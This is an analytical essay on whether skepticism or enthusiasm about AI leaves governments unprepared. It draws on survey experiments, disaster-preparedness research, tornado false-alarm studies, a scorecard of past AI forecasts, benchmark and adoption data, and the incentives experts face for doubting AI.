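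The experiment may not have convinced anybody, which weakens it as evidence against the charge that skeptics leave societies unprepared. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that respondents hardly changed their views on when job losses would occur. Only the group that read about 2060 became significantly more worried, perhaps because that date seemed more credible. If the people who read "2026" didn't believe it, their answers can't show what believers would do. The experiment is better evidence that a short warning doesn't convince people than that believers fail to prepare.

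The study could also have missed a small effect. Four equal groups would have about 610 people each. If a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups of that size is hard to tell from chance.

A larger experiment did find effects of about that size. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read one of three versions of a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced version combined the two. In the control group, which read no statement, 64%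 wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about it. The table shows the change each version produced, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
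| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

A warning can increase demand for government action, but it did not make people more willing to act themselves, and it did little to raise support for particular policies. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, which suggests that raising the subject mattered more than making people afraid. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the differences between the groups had disappeared.

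Battiston and colleagues also checked whether people did what they said they would. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but about 3% signed one on Change.org, or about one in fourteen of those who said they would. The survey's design probably widened the gap, because the polling company allowed the link only on the last screen, after other questions. Even so, the gap is a reason to be wary of treating stated support in polls as political pressure.

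Watching AI do their own work may persuade people more than reading a politician's speech about it. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models doing the task they spent most of their working time on. The videos affected support for restrictive measures, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Workers could have concluded from the videos that the government should slow AI or that it should prepare to help people who lose their jobs, and they seem to have mostly drawn the first conclusion.

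A British experiment found nearly the reverse. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults and gave some of them direct experience of generative AI. Those people felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, yet they showed more support for progressive social policy. If that result is reliable, people can support a safety net without fearing for their own jobs, and belief in AI's power can encourage preparation without alarm, although one study of this size is limited evidence.

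None of these experiments changed anybody's convictions for long. A few paragraphs from an invented politician are a weak substitute for years of hearing from trusted writers that AI is fake, so removing those writers' influence could have a larger effect than adding one message. But about two thirds of the control group already wanted intervention. Politicians were already ignoring that majority, and increasing it by seven percentage points would not necessarily change what they did.

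### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Skeptics often argue that focusing on extinction draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the *Guardian* in September 2026 that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues, SmarterArticles reports. If she is right, people convinced of extreme dangers would prepare less for ordinary ones.

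*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasized its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They were already much more worried about immediate risks than about catastrophic ones, and they still worried about immediate risks after reading the catastrophic headlines. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of "alertness to present problems".

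That is good evidence about what readers worry about, but weaker evidence about governments. A voter can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, while a committee that spends its session on superintelligence has less time for hiring software. Noema's complaint about misplaced political attention is about governments, so a survey of the public can't settle it.

Extinction may still be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people, while jobs and children had the most. They think this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to imagine a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared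 in August 2025.

Three of the four researchers work for foundations or think tanks that want more public action on AI, and the fourth works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They have a practical interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious reason to prefer messages about jobs to messages about extinction. A harder problem for them is that they credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with moving the public on an extreme danger. They answer that viewers could connect the film to Hiroshima and to memories of bombed cities. They may be right, but then incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after they tested their messages, could also make extreme AI risks easier to imagine.

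### Why convinced officials may still wait

Suppose an official is fully convinced. She still has to win elections, and voters may not reward her for preventing something.

The best-known evidence concerns natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared government disaster spending with election results in the United States and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. It estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

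Hardly anyone doubts that floods and hurricanes happen. If governments underprepare even for these, skepticism is not needed to explain why they underprepare for AI. Officials who were persuaded of the danger from AI would still have the same incentive to wait.

The problem gets worse the further away the danger is. An official who leaves office in 2031 may be certain that AI will cause mass unemployment in 2038. If she starts rebuilding the tax system in 2027, she takes the political damage during her own term and a successor gets the benefit. More certainty wouldn't change that, but an earlier date might, since she would still be in office when voters found out whether she had prepared.

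Other research is more favorable to voters. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor in American counties from 1970 to 2006. They found that voters punished incumbents for damage from severe weather, which no politician controls, but responded far more strongly to what officials did about it. This gives officials a reason to be ready to respond, but a weaker reason to prevent the damage, because voters see rescues but not the floods that levees stop.

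Politicians may get credit sooner for preparing for AI than for preparing for floods, but the benefits are harder to estimate. Much preparation for AI consists of rules, and a politician can announce a popular rule on the day it passes, without waiting for a disaster to show it was needed. The polls suggest that such rules would be popular. However, a mayor knows roughly how often the river floods and what a levee does, while nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. So Healy and Malhotra's ratio of 15 to 1 can't be applied to AI, where money spent on preparation might prevent nothing.

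Battiston and colleagues suggest another reason for politicians to hold back. Parties don't yet know who will gain or lose from AI, so they don't know which voters to appeal to. Parties also tend to look for issues that divide the public, but in this experiment political messages about AI pushed people toward the balanced petition. Of those who signed on Change.org, 52% chose it, compared with 36% for the pessimistic petition and 12% for the optimistic one. On this account, a party strategist who expected AI to transform the economy could still advise a candidate to campaign on something else.

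### Whether false alarms wear people out

Skeptics counter that if people hear repeatedly that AI is about to take their jobs or kill them, and it doesn't, they may ignore a later warning that is correct. In that case, exaggeration rather than skepticism would leave society unprepared.

Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because American forecasters issue many of them and know afterward which were wrong. About 75% are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that, other things being equal, tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical amount of variation between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

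That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter used casualties to infer that people ignored sirens and did not observe anyone doing so. Areas with many false alarms could also have storms that are more dangerous in ways the analysis did not capture.

Surveys of residents suggest otherwise. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in four rounds. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of the warnings, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, so the actual rate was unlikely to make them tire of warnings. Yet those who believed false alarms were more common were also more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely both notice the false alarms and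 act.

These surveys rely on self-reports, and people may describe more sensible behavior than they show when a siren sounds. The two kinds of study measure different things, and neither refutes the other. False alarms may lead to deaths, but public complacency is a less certain explanation than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more real dangers. In *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a forecaster told The Christian Science Monitor that forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years but that they had adopted a higher threshold for issuing a warning. As a result, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less notice. Simmons told the same newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. AI researchers who speak up only when they are nearly sure would face the same trade-off,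 but without the record of thousands of past storms that helps forecasters set their threshold.

### Forecasts without a date

People can soon see whether a tornado warning was right, because it covers a small area and expires within the hour. The prediction that AI will destroy humanity "at some point in the future" has no end date, so nobody can call it a false alarm, and it can't wear out the public in the way skeptics fear. For the same reason, it does little to help officials decide when to start preparing.

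Forecasts with dates are more useful than those without, but they are also easier to discredit. Hinton's prediction about radiologists had a five-year limit and failed. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang's respondents read that AI might replace a wide range of workers by 2026. A nurse who remembers that forecast and still has her job may trust the next one less. Coxon told the BBC in September 2026 that his worst case was two years, or in one scenario between six months and a year. If his worst case has not happened by the end of 2028, skeptics will be able to use his forecast as an example.

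Probabilities complicate this. If Hubinger's estimate of the risk is 10%, the most likely result by his own account is that nothing of the kind happens within the decade. Many people will then conclude that he was wrong, although his forecast allowed for exactly that. How much trust should he lose? Imagine a listener who thinks it equally likely that a warner is right about the probability *p* and that the event cannot happen at all. If the period passes without the event, the listener should now put the chance that the warner was right at

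(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

If a warning of a 10% chance comes to nothing, trust in the warner should fall from 50% to about 47%. If the warning was of 90%, trust should fall to about 9%. Five such warnings of 10% would reduce it to 37%. A careful warner therefore keeps more trust after several false alarms than an exaggerating one keeps after a single false alarm, provided that listeners remember the number. If "more than 10%" becomes "AI will kill us all" in a headline, the careful warner loses trust as though he had exaggerated.

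Simmons and Sutter found that tornado warnings reduced deaths most when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead, according to a summary in Black and Ashley (2011). With longer notice, deaths were higher than with no warning, possibly because people decided that the alarm was false when no tornado appeared. If people respond similarly to warnings about AI, a warning early enough for a treaty that takes ten years would also give them plenty of time to stop believing it.

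The comparison is loose, however. People waiting for a tornado have stopped what they were doing and want to get back to it, while hardly anyone has interrupted daily life to wait for superintelligence. Taking shelter also protects the person who does it and takes only a few minutes, whereas preparing for AI takes institutions years. But institutions can put much of that preparation into laws and staff that stay in place after the public loses interest, so a warning that holds attention for one legislative session might be enough if legislators act on it.

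There is little sign so far that Americans have stopped believing warnings about AI. In a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, reported by SmarterArticles, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, and 48% wanted to pause development, compared with 31% who wanted to continue. The poll took place within days of Coxon's resignation, and its question differs from Yahoo/YouGov's, so the two results don't establish a trend. If the concern is that people will stop responding to warnings, a better test than measuring belief would be to follow the same people before and after a warning with a specific date proves wrong, and record whether they support or do less when the next warning comes.

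## How the predictions of doubters and enthusiasts have turned out

Doubt and enthusiasm about AI can mislead a government only where they are wrong. Both sides have made predictions specific enough that we can check what was said and when, what the deadline was, and what happened. Predictions without a deadline can't be scored this way, but they can still mislead people who act on them.

### Marcus's prompts

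The longest-running test of a doubter's claims began in January 2020, when Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient. He had GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, continue short passages. When someone in a passage put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Marcus concluded that predicting words is different from understanding them, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. Later that year, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis ran 157 tests on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which succeeded on 45% of them.

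Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* (2022) that bigger models would fix such failures. He took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and tried them on a newer version, which got four right, one wrong and one arguable. In reply, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole set of 80 examples. Success had risen only to 50%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. They also pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. For example, GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on a log in 2020 but counted five in 2022.

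That objection is strong. If a program answers any prompt correctly 45% of the time, at random, and never improves, a retest of six of its failures will still produce at least four correct answers about a quarter of the time.

The objection can't explain GPT-4's results. In March 2023 a post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 had correctly answered all 15 of the prompts Alexander had collected. A program with a 50% success rate on each prompt would manage that about once in 33,000 attempts. Newton wrote in Platformer that GPT-4 got Marcus's prompts "all right", but the LessWrong post says its test left some of them out.

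Marcus told Newton that newer models often get the exact published examples right but miss slight variations. He had raised this possibility before, and noted in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that nobody outside the companies could check it because the companies kept their training data secret. After GPT-4 appeared, he complained more broadly in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that without this information nobody could explain why the model succeeded or predict where it would fail.

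Readers of the LessWrong post tried to check this. One reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another observed that the web pages discussing the prompts mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying from them would not obviously teach a model the right ones. Neither point rules out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on corrected answers. Unpublished puzzles make a better test, and ARC Prize withholds the ones it uses to score ARC-AGI-3. Even so, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months.

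In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of GPT-4 failures within a day of getting full access. He was probably right, since LessWrong readers soon caught the model misidentifying the third word of a sentence. But he did not predict that AI would stop improving. He told Newton in 2024 that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because developers had added something besides more data and computing power. They did, for example by training models to work through problems step by step, so Marcus has a fair claim to have been right about the method. But a minister preparing for AI fraud needs to know how well the systems work, whatever method produced them, and anyone who judged that by the failed prompts was badly out of date within three years.

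### Forecasts that the boom would end

Marcus's financial forecasts have done worse. In 2023 he wrote in Communications of the ACM that the generative AI field, "at least at current valuations", could come to a fairly swift end. OpenAI was then valued at $29 billion. In March 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, about 29 times as much, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). The forecast isn't strictly false, because Marcus wrote "could" and gave no date.

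Marcus made more specific predictions in 2024. In *When will the GenAI bubble burst?*, Marcus (2024) wrote that the bubble might start to pop within about twelve months unless somebody released a true leap forward by the end of the year. That August he sent *WIRED* an essay predicting a collapse in 2025, but almost immediately decided he had been too cautious. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, Marcus (2024) wrote that the collapse was days or weeks away and would likely come before the end of the year. He added that the technology itself would survive. The collapse did not come in 2024 or 2025.

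Two years later, Marcus (2026), in *Two ways it might all fall apart*, still expected everything to collapse "sooner or later". The economist Storm describes a bubble that is "about to burst". Neither writer gives a date. A crash in 2027 would confirm their general warning but not the 2024 forecast.

Marcus did better at predicting what the technology would fail to do. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2025), in *Review of past predictions*, predicted with high confidence that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and it didn't. Marcus also claims a perfect score on seven predictions for 2024, but several, such as "modest profits", are so vague that different graders could score them differently.

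The literary magazine *n+1* predicted a technical slowdown as well as a crash. Its essay *Large Language Muddle*, reprinted by Truthdig, says that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". An excerpt on RealClearBooks shows that the essay was out by 18 September 2025. Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which Transformer cites as evidence against the prediction, came out about two months later.

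Three releases could be a lucky run, but the research group Epoch AI has a longer record, an index that combines many tests of AI capability. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the best score was 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend since 2024. Improvement may still stall, but it did not in the year after *n+1* said it would.

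Transformer called the prediction a "stirring call to non-action", which is unfair to the rest of the essay. *n+1* urged teachers to return to exams written in class, editors to refuse machine-written work, and other workers to seek protections like those Hollywood's writers won in 2023. The essay also asked readers to learn to recognize machine prose, but admitted that this would get harder until AI stopped improving. Holding exams in class therefore doesn't depend on the forecast of a stall, but relying on teachers to recognize machine prose does.

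### What enthusiasts expected too soon

The enthusiasts' most common mistake was to expect AI to take over jobs quickly. Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, but it had not done so by 2021. Menon and Zhang showed some of their respondents a forecast that AI would be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses by 2026. That forecast has less than three months left and looks wrong, at least about nurses.

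Early in 2025 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said that AI agents were about to unleash a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport wrote in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this didn't happen that year, and described an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Agents that write code had caught on, but other kinds of work had nothing equivalent. By the following July, OpenAI's agents could break into another company's servers, so anyone who judged agents by their failure with the drop-down menu would soon have been wrong too.

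Some employers acted on such forecasts and regretted it. Bregman believes AI is advancing extremely fast, but reports that the payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer service workers with AI and then quietly rehired people because customers couldn't stand the bot. McDonald's ended a three-year trial of AI order-taking after the system kept adding bacon to ice cream orders.

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its forecasters graded their own predictions and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they expected. If that ratio held, a change they expected in three years would take about 4.6 years.

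The table applies the same test to forecasts from both sides.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Deadline | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2023 | AI boom could end fairly swiftly | None | Has not happened |
| Marcus, August 2024 | Bubble likely to collapse | End of 2024 | Wrong |
| Marcus, for 2025 | No AGI that year | End of 2025 | Right |
| *n+1*, autumn 2025 | Improvement will stall | None | Has not happened |
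| Hinton, 2016 | AI replaces radiologists | 2021 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Benioff, early 2025 | Agents transform labor | "Imminently" | Wrong for 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Rapid progress during 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |

The table can't give either side an overall accuracy rate, because these are famous predictions, and people often remember a prediction because it failed.

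### What forecasting panels got right

Panels avoid that problem by asking many people the same questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The website AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The survey therefore mostly shows how accurately people worried about powerful AI predicted the near future.

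On five tests of AI ability, their median forecasts were good. RE-Bench is scored so that 1 matches human experts.

| Test | Best score, end of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
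| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters clearly overestimated scores only on SWE-Bench Verified, and that error may have had more to do with the test than with the models. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. But The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes a later audit in which OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, would reject correct solutions. A model that solved every other problem would then score roughly 84%.

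They did less well on danger. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models in several areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A standard way to score such forecasts is to average the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1:

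(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the forecasts were furthest off on weapons, where many forecasters had doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts.

The forecasters' worst errors were about AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to end 2025 with a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year), but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap arose because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. Many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about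 0.6% did.

People who expected powerful AI by 2030 predicted the next year's AI test scores about as well as people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone's accuracy in predicting next year's test scores is therefore little reason to trust their date for AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An official who treated the median forecast as a safe, neutral assumption would probably have planned for weaker AI than was actually developed. Because this evidence comes from tests, however, it is a weaker guide to how fast AI will change hospitals or offices.

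### What AI can do and how many firms use it

Test scores rose much faster than the share of companies using AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose only from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, or about half a percentage point a month. At that rate, it would take until early 2031 for half of firms to use AI, although technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

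Large companies are adopting AI faster, but with limited financial results so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose fivefold, from $9 billion in December 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026, by Bregman's figures. The Census share could not have risen nearly that much in those five months, so much of the new money must have come from firms that already used AI and bought more of it, or from consumers and customers abroad. The Census question counts a firm that uses a chatbot once a week the same as one that has handed over most of its programming to AI, so it can miss very large changes inside firms.

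Arguments over whether the tools are worth buying have often relied on the MIT study's 95% failure rate, which by Bregman's account falls to about 75% without the companies that never ran a pilot. The 95% figure combined companies that hadn't tried AI with companies that had tried it but seen no return within six months. The first group is not evidence that the tools fail, and the second may still see a return later.

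The corrected figure has limits too. A company could have dropped a useful tool because nobody trained the staff, or called a pilot a success because its sponsor wanted it to be one. Bregman adds that, by the study's own data, more than 90% of workers at the companies regularly used ChatGPT or Claude. That share can't be typical of workers in general, since only 49% of American adults told Pew they used chatbots at all. But if even half the workers at these companies used chatbots informally, a count of official pilots would miss most of the AI use there.

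### Which preparations the errors affected

An attack on a computer network needs only one capable system and someone willing to misuse it, so the threat exists even though most firms have yet to adopt AI. In cybersecurity, the doubters' mistakes were the dangerous ones, because a security agency that judged language models by their old failures, or expected progress to stall after GPT-5, would have had too little time to prepare for the agents of July 2026. The enthusiasts weren't reliable either, since the 421 forecasters underestimated AI's performance in hacking contests by 20 percentage points.

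Biological weapons are a similar case. If even people worried about AI saw only a 30% chance that OpenAI would adopt the higher risk rating, as it later did, a government listening to either camp would have acted late. Screening synthetic DNA orders would have been a sensible precaution under either forecast.

Enthusiasts have misled people more than doubters have about how many employers use AI and for what, which affects jobs, training places and tax revenue. Klarna could rehire staff, but a hospital that had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have needed years to train new ones. Doubters were closer to the truth about most workplaces in 2025, but the growth in AI companies' revenue is a reason not to assume that adoption will stay slow. A government could fund retraining now and expand it if employers start cutting jobs, without closing medical school places because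 of a forecast.

Predictions of a crash matter most to lenders, pension funds and counties that count on taxes from data centers. Suppose a bank stopped lending to AI companies in August 2024 because Marcus expected a collapse within weeks. It gave up two years of business, but the decision will still have been worthwhile if a crash in 2027 wipes out its competitors' loans. A later crash would not make up for the two years lost by a ministry that shelved its AI rules in the same month because it expected the industry to be gone soon. The existing models would still be able to do what they can do now.

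## What experts gain and lose by doubting

Few ministers can judge what AI will be able to do in 2030, so they have to decide which experts to believe. One argument for believing skeptics less is that doubt has helped their careers. Newton wrote in Platformer that Gary Marcus, who sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016, "has gained prominence by telling anyone who will listen" that AI is wildly overhyped.

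The argument combines three claims: that audiences reward experts for doubting AI, that experts doubt because of the reward, and that their doubt is therefore a poor guide to the truth. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a researcher can become famous for an opinion she would have held anyway, and one who badly wants fame can still be right.

### Whether critics seem cleverer

The best-known evidence that criticism makes people look clever comes from the psychologist Teresa Amabile. According to the column *A Sad Fact of Life*, she took excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same critic, removed the critic's name, and edited each into a positive and a negative version. She then showed them to 55 students. They thought the negative reviewer was smarter "by a lot", Amabile recalled, but also less warm and more cruel.

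The abstract of Amabile's 1983 paper "Brilliant but Cruel", reproduced in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive people?*, describes two studies. Readers rated negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had found the positive review better and more forceful, so the quality of the criticism doesn't fully explain the ratings. Readers may have inferred competence from coldness, since Kervyn and colleagues (2016) describe a "compensation effect" in which a good opinion of someone's warmth encourages a poor opinion of their competence, and vice versa.

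Newer and much larger research mostly finds the opposite. *Are Critics More Credible?*, a working paper by Kim and Goodman (2023), reports twelve studies with about 4,800 participants in total. Participants read positive or negative consumer reviews and rated the reviewer's credibility, which included expertise and trustworthiness. In eleven of the twelve studies, they rated negative reviewers as less credible. Kim and Goodman think this is because people expect reviews to be positive and distrust reviewers who don't fit that expectation. The table shows some of the average ratings.

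| Subject of the review | Participants | Negative reviewer | Positive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 347 | 3.60 | 4.31 |
| Wine | 605 | 4.96 | 5.17 |
| Scale | 297 | 4.12 | 4.24 (could be chance) |
| Batteries and chocolates, where people expect praise | 372, shared with the next row | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Public parking and the driver's license office, where people expect complaints | | 4.21 | 4.24 |

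The penalty was about 0.7 standard deviations for the blender but only about 0.2 for the wine. It was close to zero for parking and the license office, which supports the explanation based on expectations.

The results conflict on expertise: negative reviewers seemed more expert in Amabile's study but less expert in Kim and Goodman's. This is possibly because Amabile used professional book criticism, where readers expect some severity, while Kim and Goodman used shoppers' reviews, which are mostly favorable. Credentials alone don't explain the difference, because Kim and Goodman still found a penalty for negative reviewers when they varied whether the reviewer had credentials.

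None of these experiments concerned AI, but if Kim and Goodman are right about expectations, someone who doubts AI should gain standing with people who already expect criticism of it and lose standing with people who expect praise. The critic's identity may also matter. *A Sad Fact of Life* mentions the abuse that women and minorities receive for writing intelligent criticism, whereas Amabile's negative reviewer was not treated that way.

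### Rewards and penalties in the AI debate

Marcus denies that skepticism is very rewarding. In his reply to Newton, he said he writes what he believes, "often at great personal cost". He listed Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who had ridiculed him, and said this brought him hate mail from their followers. But he also complained that Newton had overlooked his Senate testimony and his six books, one of which the *New Yorker* put on its list of the best of 2024. He seems to have gained both prominence and abuse, and the two are hard to separate because ridicule from famous executives also makes a critic better known.

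The technology critic Paris Marx goes further in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, claiming that some skeptics suffer "severe career consequences" for resisting hype that their colleagues embrace. Marx names none of them, so readers can't tell how many there are or whether their doubts were the reason. Marx's essay is more specific about what happens to enthusiasts who turn out to be wrong. In January 2024, Newton said he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency, because much of what he had written was irrelevant or about things that lost people a lot of money, but by the end of that year he had written a widely read essay about what AI skeptics get wrong.

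Marcus has not suffered much for his mistakes either. His 2024 forecast of an imminent collapse failed, and PBS was still reporting his views on AI in the autumn of 2026. If enthusiasts and doubters can both keep their audiences after bad forecasts, prominence is a poor sign of accuracy.

People who take AI seriously also report penalties. In May 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton business school, said he was limiting his posts on the social network Bluesky because "talking about AI here is just really fraught". According to Transformer, a fairly well-known left-wing journalist responded, "Maybe we can chase him off the goddamn earth too." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who has tried for decades to discuss advanced AI with left-leaning intellectuals, said people regularly call him a useful idiot for technology companies. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* complained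 of a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously", which Read attributes to spiteful banter on social media.

Salvaggio found the reverse at policy meetings, where he felt that a skeptic was "the worst thing you can be in the AI world". Anyone who insisted that AGI was implausible risked seeming unhelpful, as though they were bringing politics into an engineering discussion. Mollick's and Salvaggio's experiences are compatible if audiences punish opinions they don't expect. Bluesky's users seem to expect hostility to AI, while people at a conference on AGI expect belief in it. An expert who wants approval therefore has a reason to express doubts about AI on Bluesky and predict its success at the conference.

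These accounts are anecdotes, mostly from people who feel mistreated, and people remember insults more easily than invitations. A better study would compare the careers of similar experts who took different positions, including their promotions, grants, speaking fees and job offers. It would also have to count rewards that are less visible than a professor's quarrel on social media. For example, a researcher who impresses an AI company may receive a well-paid job that nobody outside the company hears about.

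### Whether the reward produces the doubt

An expert can be rewarded for an opinion without having changed it to get the reward. To test whether incentives affect what people say, researchers have to vary the incentives and compare the answers.

Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) summarizes two experiments that Amabile and Glazebrook published in 1982. People gave more critical evaluations when they felt insecure about their intellectual status or expected an audience of higher status. *A Sad Fact of Life* describes a later study in which Bryan Gibson, a psychologist at Central Michigan University, had 117 students watch a short film and write a review to show to a partner. He told some of them to try to appear smart and others to make the partner feel warmly toward them. Those trying to appear smart wrote significantly more negative reviews.

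Gibson's result is weaker evidence than it first seems. The comparison group was trying to be liked and so had a reason to be nicer than usual, which could explain some or all of the gap. Students writing about a film they have just seen also have little at stake. A scientist has to defend a published position to colleagues for years, which makes a negative view harder to adopt for effect and harder to give up. Gibson told the column that other researchers had hardly cited his study or followed it up.

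Marcus says he has been stating his views on neural networks publicly since 1992, long before the public cared about AI, so the attention he received after ChatGPT can't have made him a skeptic. It could still have affected how often he repeats his views, how strongly he puts them, and whether he attaches a date to a predicted collapse.

Emily Bender's case is similar. She and three coauthors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper, before ChatGPT, and other researchers have since cited the paper around 8,000 times, according to Transformer. She might have much to lose by changing her mind, because she helped coin the best-known phrase in the debate. But she also has a principled reason not to change it, since better results can't refute her argument about meaning. Either motive could explain her refusal, so the refusal isn't evidence for one over the other.

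Rewards can also change what the public hears without changing anyone's mind. For example, Ó hÉigeartaigh observes that optimists disproportionately left universities for industry. Suppose 1,000 university researchers are evenly split between optimism and doubt about rapid progress, and 60% of the optimists and 20% of the doubters take jobs at companies. The universities are left with 200 optimists and 400 doubters, while the companies have 300 optimists and 100 doubters. Although the field is still evenly divided and everyone answers sincerely, a journalist who calls only professors will find that two thirds are doubtful, and one who calls only companies will find that three quarters are optimistic.

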